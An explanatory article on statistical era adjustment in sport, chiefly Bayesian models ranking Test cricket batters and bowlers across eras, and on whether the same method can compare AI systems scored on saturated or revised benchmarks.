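# Comparing AI systems released years apart: does cricket's correction for changing eras work on AI benchmarks?

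## Why can scores from different eras not be compared directly?

Era adjustment is a statistical correction that removes the effect of a period's conditions from a performer's record. Statisticians developed it for sport, to compare champions of the 1930s with champions of today despite changes in the rules, equipment and opponents. Artificial intelligence has a similar problem over a much shorter period. Developers release new systems several times a year, and testers score them on sets of questions, many of which go out of use within a few years. As a result, a system from 2023 and one from 2026 have often never answered the same questions.

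### Test cricket

Test cricket is the long form of the international game, and national teams of eleven have played it since 1877. The teams take turns batting while the other side bowls and fields. A turn at batting, whether a team's or a single player's, is called an innings, and each team normally gets two in a match. A batter scores runs until the fielding side dismisses them, for instance by hitting the wicket with the ball or by catching a hit before it bounces. Boys and Philipson (2018), in *On the ranking of Test match batsmen*, put a batter's average score at around 30 runs and the highest at 400.

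The usual one-number summary of a career is the batting average, which is total runs divided by the number of dismissals. It differs from runs per innings because about 13% of innings end with the batter still in, or "not out", usually because the team's innings is over. A batter with scores of 40, 10 and 25 not out has 75 runs and two dismissals, so the average is 37.5, while runs per innings is 25. Boys and Philipson find this treatment of not-out innings ad hoc. To a statistician, 25 not out means "at least 25". Most careers end with an average between 20 and 40, but the Australian Donald Bradman finished on 99.94.

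The conditions behind these averages have changed. Groundstaff left pitches open to the weather until around 1960. Some early Tests had no time limit. England and Australia were the only teams for the first twelve years. By 2017 there were ten teams, some much weaker than others when they started.

### AI benchmarks and saturation

People compare AI systems using benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, called items, with a scoring rule. GPQA Diamond, for example, consists of multiple-choice science questions at graduate level. FrontierMath is much harder. It has 338 original mathematics problems, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the test's documentation page from the research group Epoch AI. A tester runs the system on every item, a grader marks the answers, and the score is usually the percentage correct.

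A benchmark can only separate systems that find it neither far too hard nor far too easy. As Epoch AI explains in an introduction to its own method of comparison, a bad system and a terrible one may both score 0%, and a very good system and an extremely good one may both score 100%. The floor can also be above zero, since guessing on questions with four options earns about 25%.

High scores are hard to compare once a benchmark is saturated, meaning that the best systems score so near the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for saturation: the gaps between the leading systems are within statistical noise, and their scores are close to the highest level that seems reachable. If the leaders bunch together well below that level, the benchmark has only stagnated, and a new kind of system may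 still score well above the rest. The team found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks, but that count depends on how much noise one assumes. When the team changed that assumption, fewer than a quarter of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation bands, although their order from least to most saturated mostly held.

GPQA Diamond, a test of a couple of hundred questions, is a clear case. On 1 September 2026, the top three scores on the *GPQA Diamond* page of Vals AI, a testing company, were 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70%, so first and third place were only one or two answers apart. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new systems.

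Newer models may have no reported scores on older tests. MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and MATH-500, a set of competition problems, were standard tests a few years ago. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no reported score on either for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5. Saturation is probably the main reason, though the paper acknowledges that developers also leave tests out because of cost or marketing. The testing company Artificial Analysis has moved MATH-500, GPQA Diamond and a harder version of MMLU to the "legacy" part of its list, *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

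### One rise, several possible causes

Missing scores make comparison difficult, but even when both periods have scores, each score depends on the conditions as well as the performer's ability.

*Bridging Different Eras in Sports* (Berry, Reese and Larkey, 1999) gives an example from ice hockey. Suppose teams scored an average of 3 goals a game in 1950 and 4 in 1990. Scoring may have become easier, attackers may have become better, or both, and nobody can tell which from the totals. Scoring could have become a third easier while attackers stayed the same, or attackers could have improved by a third while nothing else changed. Each factor could also have grown by about 15%, since 1.155 × 1.155 is about 1.33, or attackers could have become 10% worse while scoring became 48% easier. All of these explanations fit the totals, and collecting more totals of the same kind would not help.

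The point matters for real careers. Wayne Gretzky holds nearly every scoring record in hockey, but he played in the most open, high-scoring period the league has had. Once Berry and colleagues allow for that, they put him second to Mario Lemieux, with 181 points against 187 for a season at their peaks under 1996 conditions. (The margin is about the size of the uncertainty, so a tie would be a fair reading too.)

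With AI systems, a higher score can come from a better system, an easier test or a kinder grading rule.

A test can change substantially while keeping its name. Artificial Analysis publishes an Intelligence Index that combines several benchmarks into one number. For the October 2026 version, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped three tests, added two and replaced three others with revised editions. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compares the same models' index scores before and after a revision, and reports median after-to-before ratios from 0.56 to 0.88. A typical model on 50 would therefore have dropped to between 28 and 44 without any change in the model. Corrections to a test can also change scores. In June 2026 Epoch AI fixed 135 FrontierMath problems and removed another 12, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). A system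 that had correctly answered a problem with a wrong answer key could gain a mark from such a fix.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows how the grading rule can change a score. It tested 18 models on questions that people find easy, grouped in families of four close variants. The top five models scored 96% to 98% on single attempts. If one success in four is enough to pass a family, they score 100%. If all four must succeed, they average 85.8%. A chart that switched from the strict rule to the lenient one between two years would therefore show about 14 points of progress even if the models and questions had stayed the same.

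A score also depends on how much computation the system uses before answering, which many current models control with an effort setting. Artificial Analysis measured Claude Opus 5.5 at 35 on the lowest setting and 58 on the highest, which cost ten times as much per task. Cricket has no close equivalent to this setting.

### Two questions that people run together

An obvious correction is to divide each player's score by the league average of their time. This removes the effect of easier scoring, but it also removes any general improvement in the players, because the average depends on both. If the whole league scored a third more, every score is reduced in proportion, whether the conditions were easier or the players were better.

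The division works well for a peer-relative ranking, which orders performers by how far each stood above contemporaries. A common-scale ranking instead orders them by how much each would score under the same conditions. Suppose two batters, Early and Late, played in different eras, and that runs are known to have been 25% easier to come by in Early's day than in Late's.

| | Batting average | Average of contemporaries | Ratio to contemporaries | Batting average under Late's conditions |
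|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 60 | 25 | 2.4 | 48 |
| Late | 54 | 36 | 1.5 | 54 |

Early ranks above Late on raw average, and well above Late when each is compared with contemporaries, but Late ranks higher under equal conditions. Both rankings are valid. Early's contemporaries would have averaged only 20 in Late's time, so Early's large lead was over a weaker field than the one Late narrowly beat.

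Berry and colleagues note that nobody dominates golf as Ben Hogan, Sam Snead and Byron Nelson did in the 1940s and 1950s. They estimate that the best players have improved only slightly since then, while players near the bottom of the professional field have improved by about two shots a round. Many more people can now win a tournament in a good week, so a modern champion who is as good as Hogan can look much less impressive.

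The two rankings can differ even more for AI systems, because the field moves so fast. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale. The March 2023 version of GPT-4, the outstanding model of its year, scores 1.60, and Claude 2.0, a rival from a few months later, scores 1.40. GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model from 2024, scores 1.66, when OpenAI's own larger GPT-4o was already at 1.77. So a model that never led the field is level with GPT-4 or slightly ahead of it. That is useful to know when choosing a system for a job, but someone writing the history of the field may reasonably care more about how far GPT-4 was ahead in 2023.

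Berry and colleagues say they want the common-scale answer, as do Boys and Philipson. *Comparing baseball players across eras via novel Full House Modeling* (Yan, Burgos and colleagues, 2022) combines the common-scale answer with a within-era one. It starts with a player's standing among contemporaries, then accounts for the number of people who could have become professionals at the time. The best of a large pool of candidates is likely to be more talented than the best of a small one, so a high rating requires both a big lead over contemporaries and a big pool.

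The choice of method can change which player ranks higher. Ty Cobb's batting average in 1911 was higher than Tony Gwynn's in 1997, but Yan and colleagues give Gwynn the higher talent score because he came from a larger talent pool. Berry and colleagues, who compare the two at their peaks through chains of overlapping careers, put Cobb ahead, .368 to .363. That lead is within the margin of error, and a single season is not the same as a peak, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other. Still, two careful analyses rank the same men in opposite orders. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their result depends on having estimated the talent pool correctly.

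### Ability and the logit

All of these rankings compare ability, which nobody has ever observed. People observe runs and percentages, which can vary widely. Bradman averaged 99.94, yet he was out for zero in seven of his eighty innings, and zero was his most common score. A statistical model infers ability as the number that, together with the model's estimate of the conditions, best accounts for the performer's whole record. For AI systems, people usually call this number capability. Ho and colleagues grant that a single number cannot really capture what an AI system can do, but they use one because it is the simplest option.

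Percentages are awkward material for such a model, because they stop at 0 and 100 and ability presumably does not. The standard remedy is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of success. For a success rate *p*,

logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

A score of 50% means even odds and has a logit of 0. A score of 75% means odds of three to one and has a logit of 1.10. The logit is 2.20 for 90% and 4.60 for 99%. Scores below 50% have negative logits, such as −2.20 for 10%.

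On the logit scale, equal gains in percentage points can differ in size. Going from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 logits, while going from 89% to 99% adds 2.50. That seems about right, since the first system cuts its errors from 50 in a hundred to 40, and the second cuts them from 11 to 1. Berry and colleagues use the same transformation for hits and home runs in baseball.

Converting scores to logits does not recover the information lost when a benchmark saturates. A perfect score has an infinite logit, so analysts have to cap scores. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* treats everything above 99.5% as 99.5%, a logit of 5.29, which gives any two systems above that point the same value however different they are.

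It also does not separate ability from conditions. Ho and colleagues note that with only one benchmark, one can set its difficulty to zero and take the logit of the score as the system's capability. With two benchmarks, the hockey problem returns. Suppose an older system scored 75% on one test and a newer system scored 90% on another, a difference of 1.10 logits. If the second test is easier by 1.10, the two systems are equally good. If it is harder by 1.10, the newer system is ahead by 2.20. Telling these cases apart requires a bridge, meaning something the two periods share, which here could be a third system that took both tests. If that system also scored 75% on the first and 90% on the second, the most likely explanation is that the newer test is easier and the newer system is no better. In cricket, players whose careers spanned both periods can serve as the bridge.

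## How does the cricket correction work, and what does it find?

Boys and Philipson fitted their model to every innings by the 2,855 men who played Test cricket between the first match in 1877 and August 2017. They included players who batted only once, whom published tables of batting averages usually leave out. For each innings they knew the runs, whether the batter was out, his age, the year, the opposing country, whether he was playing at home, and which of the match's four innings it was. There is little data from the early years because few Tests were played. The hundredth Test took place in 1908, 31 years after the first, whereas the second thousand took only 27 years, from 1984 to 2011.

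Scorecards do not record many changes in the game, such as the covering of pitches or the arrival of one-day internationals in 1971. The model captures these changes mainly through the year of each innings.

### The equation

The model predicts how many runs a batter should average in a given situation. If λ is that expected number, then

log λ = θ + δ(year) + f(age) + ζ(home or away) + ν(match innings) + ξ(opposition) + ω(opposition, decade)

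| Term | Meaning | Where it equals zero |
|---|---|---|
| θ | The batter's ability | No fixed point |
| δ | Year effect: how much easier or harder that year made scoring for everyone | 2017 |
| f | Ageing: the cost of being younger or older than one's best age | The batter's own peak age |
| ζ | Playing at home or away | Home |
| ν | Which of the match's four innings it is | First innings |
| ξ | Strength of the opposing country | Australia |
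| ω | Change in that country's strength between decades | The latest decade, and Australia in every decade |

Terms that add on a log scale multiply on the scale of runs. Boys and Philipson estimate that playing away multiplies a batter's expected runs by 0.90. Batting in the second, third or fourth innings of the match, when the pitch has worn and the pressure is usually higher, multiplies them by 0.95, 0.90 and 0.84 respectively. A batter expected to score 60 at home in the first innings would therefore be expected to score 60 × 0.90 × 0.84, or about 45, away in the fourth. In logs, the same calculation is 4.09 − 0.11 − 0.17 = 3.81. If the opponents were the West Indies of the 1980s, who cut scores by 20 to 25%, the expected score would fall to about 35.

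The correction does the same calculation in reverse, estimating a batter's ability from his average and the conditions he batted in. A batter who averages 45 away in the fourth innings is as good as one who averages 60 at home in the first.

The equation has no unique solution without the zero points in the table, because adding 0.1 to every year effect and subtracting 0.1 from every ability would predict the same scores. Once they are set, a batter's ability gives the runs he would average at his peak age, at home, in the first innings against the Australia of 2017. A different reference year would multiply every batter's figure by the same factor and leave the order essentially unchanged.

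Because the model fixes Australia at zero in every decade, it cannot separate the effect of strong Australian bowling from that of difficult conditions. Each year effect therefore measures how hard it was to bat against Australia that year.

Each batter has his own ageing curve, f(a) = −α₂(a − α₁)², where α₁ is his peak age and α₂ sets how steeply he improves before it and declines after it. For example, a batter with a peak at 28 and α₂ of 0.005 scores about 2% fewer runs at 26 or 30 than at his peak, and 22% fewer at 21 or 35. Most of the estimated peaks are in the late twenties.

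### How overlapping careers connect the eras

The year effects depend on overlapping careers to link players from different eras, an idea that Boys and Philipson take from Berry and colleagues. Suppose batter A played only in the 1950s and averaged 50, while batter C played only in the 1970s and averaged 40. Batter B played in both decades and, after allowing for his age and opponents, averaged 45 in the first and 36 in the second. The year effect is the only term left in the equation to explain why B's average fell by a fifth. If conditions lowered B's average by a fifth, they would have lowered A's by a fifth too, so A would have averaged 40 in the 1970s and is as good as C.

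One man's decline could be bad luck, so the model uses every overlapping career at once. A chain of six overlaps connects Bradman to Joe Root, who was in the England team in 2017. Bradman first played in 1928, Len Hutton in 1937, Garfield Sobers in 1954, Sunil Gavaskar in 1971, Allan Border in 1978, Sachin Tendulkar in 1989 and Root in 2012, and each man was still playing when the next one started.

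Some years had few Tests, and an estimate from one such year alone could swing wildly. Boys and Philipson deal with this through the prior. In Bayesian statistics, a prior is a statement of which values are plausible before one looks at the data, and the data then revise it. Their prior for the year effects is a random walk that starts in 2017 and goes backwards:

δ(year) = δ(following year) + a random step

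Before the data come in, the best guess for any year except the first and last is the average of the years on either side. An unusual season therefore moves that year's estimate only part of the way towards the season's own data, unless the neighbouring seasons shifted in the same direction.

The prior allows a typical step of about 10% from one year to the next. Random steps partly cancel, so over a century they add up to about ten times one step on the log scale, a factor of 2.7 in either direction. The prior smooths each year towards its neighbours but barely constrains the general level of 1917, which has to be estimated from overlapping careers. The data favoured slightly smaller steps than the prior did, which Boys and Philipson take as a sign that they had not smoothed too much.

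Abilities also have a prior, a single bell curve on the log scale for players of every period. The data determine its centre and width. The prior keeps the estimate for a player with few innings close to that of an ordinary player, so a man who made 80 in his only innings does not go to the top of the list.

### Not-outs and ducks

The equation gives only an average, λ, so the model also has to describe how scores vary around it. The Poisson, the simplest distribution for counts, predicts far too little variation for cricket. Under it, a batter who averages 60 would score between about 52 and 68 in two innings out of three. Boys and Philipson instead use the negative binomial distribution, in which the variance of the scores is λ(1 + λ/η). The number η differs between batters and is typically close to 1. At η = 1, the same batter's scores have a standard deviation of about 60, compared with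 less than 8 under the Poisson.

If η is exactly 1, a batter is equally likely to get out at every score, whether he has made 3 runs or 103. The ordinary batting average relies on this assumption, which Boys and Philipson find unreasonable.

The next problem is the 13% of innings that end not out. Two statisticians modelled cricket scores in 1945. Wood counted not-out innings as finished, while Elderton pretended that the batter carried on from the same score at the start of his next innings, which he called a "pleasant fiction". Boys and Philipson treat a not-out score as a censored observation, meaning a measurement known only to be at least a certain size. Their model uses the probability of scoring exactly 25 for a completed innings of 25, and the probability of scoring 25 or more for 25 not out.

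Being out for 25 and being 25 not out have different effects on the estimate of a batter's average. With η = 1, a batter who averages 30 is more likely than one who averages 60 to be out for exactly 25 (1.4% against 1.1%), but less likely to reach 25 (44% against 66%). So if a batter could be either of the two, getting out for 25 lowers the estimate, while 25 not out raises it. This treatment assumes that being left not out carries no other information about how the innings would have continued.

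The model treats scores of zero, or ducks, separately. They make up almost 11% of the scores, but with η = 1 a batter who averages 60 should make one only about once in 61 innings. The usual explanation is that batters are vulnerable until they have adjusted to the pitch and the light, which cricketers call getting your eye in. For each batter the model adds an extra probability π of a duck, typically about 8%, and 7% for Bradman. The published figures for ability already include the effect of these extra ducks.

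With these additions, the model reproduces the total number of ducks, and its predicted probabilities for other ranges of scores are fairly close to how often those scores occurred.

### Few bad years, many weak opponents

After adjusting for age, venue and opponents, Boys and Philipson find that the year in which a man batted made little measurable difference, with very few exceptions. The clearest is 1887 to 1891, when conditions favoured bowlers and made runs hard to get. The next is 2009, a good year for batting, with four of the sixteen highest team totals in Test history.

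Opponents mattered more. Twenty combinations of opposing country and decade differed appreciably from the reference, Australia in the 2010s. Six were harder to score against and fourteen were easier. England in the 1880s and 1950s and the West Indies in the 1980s each reduced scores by 20 to 25%. New teams were weaker, and batters scored about 30% more against New Zealand in the 1930s than against the reference, over 30% more against Zimbabwe and over 50% more against Bangladesh. Boys and Philipson also tried five-year periods instead of decades and found little difference.

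In practice, a player gains or loses from the correction mainly because of the opponents he faced. A modern batter who made many of his runs against Bangladesh can lose more than one who played in a difficult year.

### The ranking

The top thirty includes these eight players. Expected runs are for the standard situation, at peak age.

| Rank | Player | Debut | Innings | Expected runs | Standard deviation | Median rank | 95% rank interval |
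|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Donald Bradman | 1928 | 80 | 93.7 | 14.3 | 2 | 1–14 |
| 2 | Steve Smith | 2010 | 100 | 66.3 | 10.1 | 27 | 3–158 |
| 3 | Garfield Sobers | 1954 | 160 | 64.1 | 7.9 | 33 | 5–137 |
| 4 | George Headley | 1930 | 40 | 63.2 | 12.8 | 40 | 2–360 |
| 11 | Sachin Tendulkar | 1989 | 329 | 61.2 | 6.4 | 46 | 10–139 |
| 15 | Graeme Pollock | 1963 | 41 | 59.2 | 11.7 | 69 | 3–406 |
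| 20 | Kane Williamson | 2010 | 110 | 58.0 | 10.4 | 81 | 4–343 |
| 25 | Adam Voges | 2015 | 31 | 57.2 | 14.2 | 91 | 3–644 |

In the model, Bradman is 27 runs ahead of Smith, while fewer than ten runs separate Smith from the player in thirtieth place. *Quantifying individual performance in Cricket* (2012), which ranks players by a network method, lists Pollock's 60.9 as the next-best raw batting average after Bradman's, which puts Bradman's raw lead at about 39 runs. His lead is nearly a third smaller in the model, but still far larger than any other gap in the table. Pollock drops from second by raw average to fifteenth in the model, though he could plausibly be third or four-hundredth because he played only 41 innings.

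Still, the new list resembles the ranking by career average, with 23 players in the top thirty of both. Nineteen of the new top thirty are also in the top thirty of the International Cricket Council (ICC) best-ever ratings, which record each player's peak on an index weighted towards recent innings. Five are in neither of the other top thirties, including Steve Waugh, who is sixth on the new list, and Martin Crowe, who is eighth.

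One advantage of these estimates over the ICC ratings is that they are in runs. In *Finding your feet*, a paper on how batters' abilities change over a career, Stevenson and Brewer (2021) point out that all we can learn about Smith's ability from his ICC rating of 911 is that he ranks first among active players. The ICC also does not publish its formula. An estimate of 66.3 runs per innings against a named opponent is easier to interpret and dispute.

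### Why the ranks are so uncertain

The second-best batter in the table has a median rank of 27 because of how Boys and Philipson calculate ranks. Their method produces 10,000 sets of abilities, each consistent with the data and the priors, with more probable values appearing more often. They rank all 2,855 players in every set, so each player has 10,000 ranks. A player's 95% rank interval leaves out the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of his ranks.

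In any one of these sets, dozens of players will come out higher than their own average estimate, and some of them will pass Smith. Most will be different players in the next set. Smith has the second-highest expected runs, yet he is usually not second. Even Bradman's median rank of 2 means that somebody else finishes ahead of him in at least half of the sets, though no particular rival does so regularly. (The text of the paper mentions that no batter has a median rank of two, which its own table contradicts.)

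The underlying problem is short careers and erratic scores. The median career is 12 innings, a quarter of the players had four or fewer, and the longest career had 329. If a batter's scores have a standard deviation about equal to their average, the average of *n* innings has a standard error of about that average divided by √*n*. For a batter whose true average is 60, that is 17 runs after 12 innings and 6 runs after 100. But everyone ranked second to thirtieth is between 66.3 and 56.6.

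The same rough formula gives the number of innings needed to tell two players apart. Players averaging 55 and 50 would each need nearly 900 innings, almost three times the longest career on record, for the gap between them to reach two standard errors. Jacques Kallis, in tenth place, and Tendulkar, in eleventh, are 0.1 runs apart and would each need about three million. A press release from Northumbria University quotes Boys as saying that an accurate ranking would need "millions of innings", which is about right for neighbours in the table.

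The correction probably adds to the uncertainty. The rough formula gives a standard error of 3.4 runs for Tendulkar's 329 innings, but the model gives 6.4. Part of the difference presumably comes from estimating his ageing curve, the year effects and the strength of his opponents from the same limited data. Tendulkar started young and played for more than twenty years, so many of his innings are only indirect evidence of how good he was at his peak.

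Boys and Philipson also list influences they could not include. They had too little data to estimate an effect for each ground, and they treat an opposing country as equally strong throughout a decade, even if its best bowler missed a match. They deliberately left out batting position, reasoning that teams choose it to suit the player.

### Bowlers

Bowlers are traditionally judged by their average, the number of runs they concede per wicket, so lower is better. The lowest averages all belong to men who played more than a century ago, which is unusual in sport. George Lohmann of England holds the record, at 10.75. Philipson (2021), in *A truncated mean-parameterised Conway-Maxwell-Poisson model*, uses the records of 2,148 bowlers from 1877 to February 2020 to examine whether these early players were really the best.

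The model predicts how many wickets a bowler takes in an innings from the runs he conceded, his ability, the opposing country, whether he played at home or away, the match innings, and whether his team won the toss. (The long name in the title refers to a distribution for counts that lets each bowler be more or less consistent than a Poisson distribution would allow.) The strength of each opposing country follows a smooth curve over time instead of changing at the end of each decade. The model has no separate year effect, so these curves must also account for any changes in conditions. It also has no ageing curve, so a bowler's ability is his level over his whole career, whereas a batter's ability in the earlier model is his level at his peak.

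Lohmann falls from first to 52nd. Muttiah Muralitharan of Sri Lanka, who is 45th by average, comes first. His estimate of 2.04 means he took wickets at about twice the rate of an average bowler in the same situation.

The early bowlers move down mainly because they faced weak batting teams. Most countries batted badly when they first played Tests, and the most extreme case in the data set is South Africa in its first years, when it faced only England and Australia. A low bowling average against such a team is weaker evidence of a bowler's skill than the same average against an established team. The adjustment does not move every early bowler down. Sydney Barnes, who first played in 1901, is second with 1.86, and three men who started between 1887 and 1893 are in the top thirty.

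Muralitharan's rise has a second cause. The ordinary average implies that a bowler who concedes twice as many runs should take twice as many wickets, but Philipson finds that the number of wickets begins to level off beyond about 50 runs. There are only ten to take, and four or five bowlers share them. The average therefore underrates anyone who bowls for long periods, as spin bowlers like Muralitharan often do, and most spin bowlers rank higher in the model.

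Philipson gives standard deviations but no rank intervals. The standard deviations suggest that the order at the top is also uncertain here. Muralitharan leads Barnes, who bowled in only 50 innings, by 0.18, and the standard deviation for Barnes alone is also 0.18.

### Other corrections in cricket

A different correction can rank a different player first. An earlier ranking by Rohde takes a batter's career runs and subtracts what an average player of his era would have scored in the same number of innings. According to the BCCI, the Indian cricket board, this puts Tendulkar ahead of Bradman. The method rewards long careers, and Tendulkar played four times as many innings as Bradman. It is a sensible measure of how much a player contributed over his career, but it doesn't show which of the two would score more in a single innings.

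Stevenson and Brewer question the assumption that a batter's ability rises to a single peak and then declines. They use a Gaussian process, a flexible curve that can rise and fall several times but does not jump. It can therefore represent a player who takes time to settle into international cricket, or who loses form for a while and recovers it. Their model also lets ability change during an innings, as the batter adjusts to the conditions. They mainly want to estimate how good a player is at a given moment and predict how he will do next, so they are less concerned with ranking players from different eras.

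The most recent work covers Twenty20, the short form of the game in which each team faces at most 120 legal balls. *Context-adjusted Player Evaluation for Twenty20 Cricket* (Bandyopadhyay, 2026) uses 2.7 million deliveries from 2005 to 2026. It models the expected runs from each ball, again as a product of multipliers, including one for the year and the phase of the innings. The model can include details that Boys and Philipson had to leave out, such as the ground and the individual bowler. The year multipliers range only from 0.96 to 1.14, rising slightly in recent seasons. The ground explains far more of the variation in scoring than the year does.

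But this equation has no term for the batter's own ability. His rating is the runs he scored beyond what an average batter would have made in the same situation. Like dividing by a league average, this removes any general improvement in the players, so the result is closer to a ranking of batters against their peers, even though it covers two decades. The recent rise in the year multipliers may reflect better batting as well as easier conditions.

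## What has to be true for the correction to be valid?

The cricket model takes its main idea from Berry and colleagues, who built similar models for 1,136 ice hockey forwards, 488 golfers and 7,031 baseball batters. Their hockey equation has only three terms:

log(expected points per game) = ability + year effect + ageing

Berry and colleagues estimate that a hockey forward expected to score 100 points in 1996 would have scored 140 in the mid-1970s or early 1980s. This estimate assumes that enough careers overlap, that one result does not affect the next, that the ageing term has the right shape, and that a change in conditions helps or hurts everyone equally.

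### Overlapping careers

An overlap measures a change in conditions more precisely when its players have more innings. Suppose 20 batters have eight innings each in two successive years. The standard deviation of cricket scores is about equal to their average, so the group's average in each year has a standard error of about 8%, and the change between years has a standard error of about 11%. That is as large as a typical yearly change under Boys and Philipson's prior. Longer careers help because someone who plays for fifteen years links the first year directly to the last.

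Hockey has some unusually convincing overlaps. Gordie Howe, Stan Mikita and Jean Beliveau were at their peak age in the 1960s, yet Berry and colleagues note that they scored better than ever as old players in the 1970s. Ageing should have lowered their totals, so scoring must have become easier. Most overlaps are less clear, because a veteran's scores could fall due to age or harder conditions.

### Independent outcomes

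Both models assume that a player's results are independent after allowing for ability, age and conditions, so a hundred in one innings doesn't make a hundred in the next more likely. The opposite idea, that success breeds success, is called the "hot hand". Berry and colleagues found no conclusive evidence for it, though they thought golf was the most likely of the sports they studied to have it. Boys and Philipson cite two cricket studies, from 1993 and 2007, that found batting scores were consistent with a random sequence.

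Ram, Nandan and Sornette (2022), in *Significant hot hand effect in the game of cricket*, reach the opposite conclusion. They took batters with at least 30 matches and measured how close together each man's three best scores came in his career. Then they shuffled the order of his matches and measured again. The best scores were closer together in the real careers than in the shuffled ones.

But shuffling removes more than streaks. A batter who peaks at 28, or who plays two series in a row against a weak team, will also tend to have his best scores close together, and the cricket model already allows for age and opponents. The shuffling result is therefore only weak evidence against what the model needs, which is that scores are independent once age and opponents are accounted for. Results from basketball are mixed. *The hot hand in the wild* (Pelechrinis and Winston, 2022) finds that some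 players have hot streaks, but that the average player does worse than expected after several successful shots.

Mild streakiness would mainly make the estimates less certain. If the correlation between successive innings were 0.1 and faded quickly for innings further apart, the standard error of a batter's average would be about 11% larger. Cricket's rank intervals are already so wide that this would change little.

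### The shape of ageing

The players who link two eras are older in the second, so every link depends on the ageing curve. Berry and colleagues estimate a separate value for each age, which lets the average curve take almost any shape. They then stretch or compress the curve's rise and its decline for each player. The average hockey forward peaks at 27 and has fallen to 75% of his best by 34, the age at which golfers peak.

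They also tried a quadratic curve and found it too rigid because it predicted far worse performances for older players than the flexible curve did. Boys and Philipson use a quadratic anyway, following a suggestion in the published discussion of Berry and colleagues' paper. Their curve fits the adjusted scores reasonably well for the players they plot.

Selection is another problem because players who decline sharply tend to lose their places and stop producing data. *Filling the Gaps* (2022) treats the seasons they would have played as missing data and fills them in statistically. With those seasons included, baseball players decline faster with age than earlier estimates suggested. If the estimated aging curve declines too gently, a model will attribute part of a veteran's fall to harder conditions and overrate newcomers who score well in those conditions.

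The bridge models are partly protected against this because they account for each player's own skill. In the simulations in *Estimation of Player Aging Curves Using Regression and Imputation* (2021), methods that did so came closer to the true aging curve.

### Additivity

A model is additive if each condition has the same effect on everyone, on the scale the model uses. In the hockey equation, a year that raises one forward's expected scoring by 40% raises every forward's by 40%. It follows that if player A is better than player B today, he would also have been better fifty years ago. (For AI, the matching assumption is that a benchmark is equally hard for every generation of systems.)

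The correction assumes that a change in conditions affects all batters equally, which is easy to doubt. If covering cricket pitches helped batters who struggled on wet ground more than it helped the others, no single number for the year would be right for both groups.

In hockey, Bernie Nicholls scored 78 points in 1987–88 and 150 the next season, when Wayne Gretzky had become his teammate. The year effect cannot explain this, because most other forwards had no such jump, and the model has no term for teammates. Berry and colleagues think interactions between teammates are why their hockey model fits worst. It explains 79% of the variation in season totals, while they calculate that a correct model would explain 91%. For batting averages in baseball, where teammates matter less, the figures are 60% and 62%.

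### Why the scores cannot reveal a steady drift

Suppose all four assumptions hold. There is still a problem, because a player's age is the current year minus the year of birth:

year = birth year + age

Take any solution of the cricket model and choose a number *c*. Then make three changes:

- add *c* × (year − 2017) to the year effects
- subtract *c* × (age − 28) from the ageing curves
- subtract *c* × (birth year − 1989) from the abilities

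The constants cancel, so the total change to any prediction is *c* × (year − age − birth year), which is always zero. The new version therefore fits every innings exactly as well as the old one.

This can change the ranking substantially. Donald Bradman was born in 1908 and Steve Smith in 1989, and their published estimates are 93.7 and 66.3 runs. Suppose batting has become harder by 0.43% a year more than the published year effects show. Over the 81 years between their births, that multiplies Bradman's estimate by 0.71, to 66 runs, level with Smith. The model would fit the scores equally well if each batter's ageing curve also rose 0.43% a year more than the published one (or fell that much less). A drift of the same size in the other direction would put Bradman at 133.

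Drift hardly changes comparisons between contemporaries. George Headley, who made his debut two years after Bradman, has an estimate of 63.2, and no plausible drift over that time would close the gap between him and Bradman.

Sudden changes and bends in the year effects are also reliable, because only the straight-line part is ambiguous. The years from 1887 to 1891 remain hard for batting compared with the years around them. In hockey, an extra drift of 1% a year would change the mid-1970s estimate of 140 points to about 113 or 173, depending on its direction, but scoring would still have bent downwards after its peak.

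One-year forecasts are little help in finding the drift. Berry and colleagues used data up to 1996 to predict the 1997 season and did well for most of the leading players, predicting 103 points for Gretzky, who scored 97, and 84 for Eric Lindros, who scored 79. But a drift of 1% a year would change a forecast of 100 points by only about one point, and the standard errors of these forecasts were 12 to 15 points.

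They also tested their method on artificial careers, including some in which players gradually improved or declined, and found no systematic bias. That is reassuring to the extent that real careers follow similar patterns.

### How the priors settle it

Since the scores fit every version equally well, something else has to choose between them. In the cricket model, one might expect the fixed shape of the ageing curve to do so, but subtracting a straight line from a quadratic just gives another quadratic:

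−α₂(a − α₁)² − c(a − α₁) = −α₂(a − α₁ + c/2α₂)² + c²/4α₂

Here *a* is age, α₁ is the peak age and α₂ is the steepness. The peak moves from α₁ to α₁ − c/2α₂, and the small constant left over goes into the player's ability. When α₂ is 0.005, the drift that brings Bradman level with Smith moves the peak by 0.43 years, so Bradman's whole lead over Smith is equivalent to batters peaking about five months later.

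Nobody knows the peak age of Test batters to within five months from other evidence, so the result depends on the priors. Boys and Philipson's prior for each batter's peak age is a bell curve centred on 30, with a standard deviation of two years. Moving one batter's peak by five months barely changes how well a solution fits this prior, but moving all 2,855 can change it a lot. The prior for ability is a single bell curve for all players, so it favours solutions in which early and late players are about equally good on average. The prior for the year effects matters much less, because it allows yearly steps far larger than a drift of 0.43%.

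Social scientists have the same difficulty when they try to separate the effects of age, period and generation on opinions or health. *Thoughts on new statistical procedures for age-period-cohort analyses* (2009) accepts that the data alone cannot show which of the possible trends is right, but argues that knowledge of the subject can make some choices more sensible than others.

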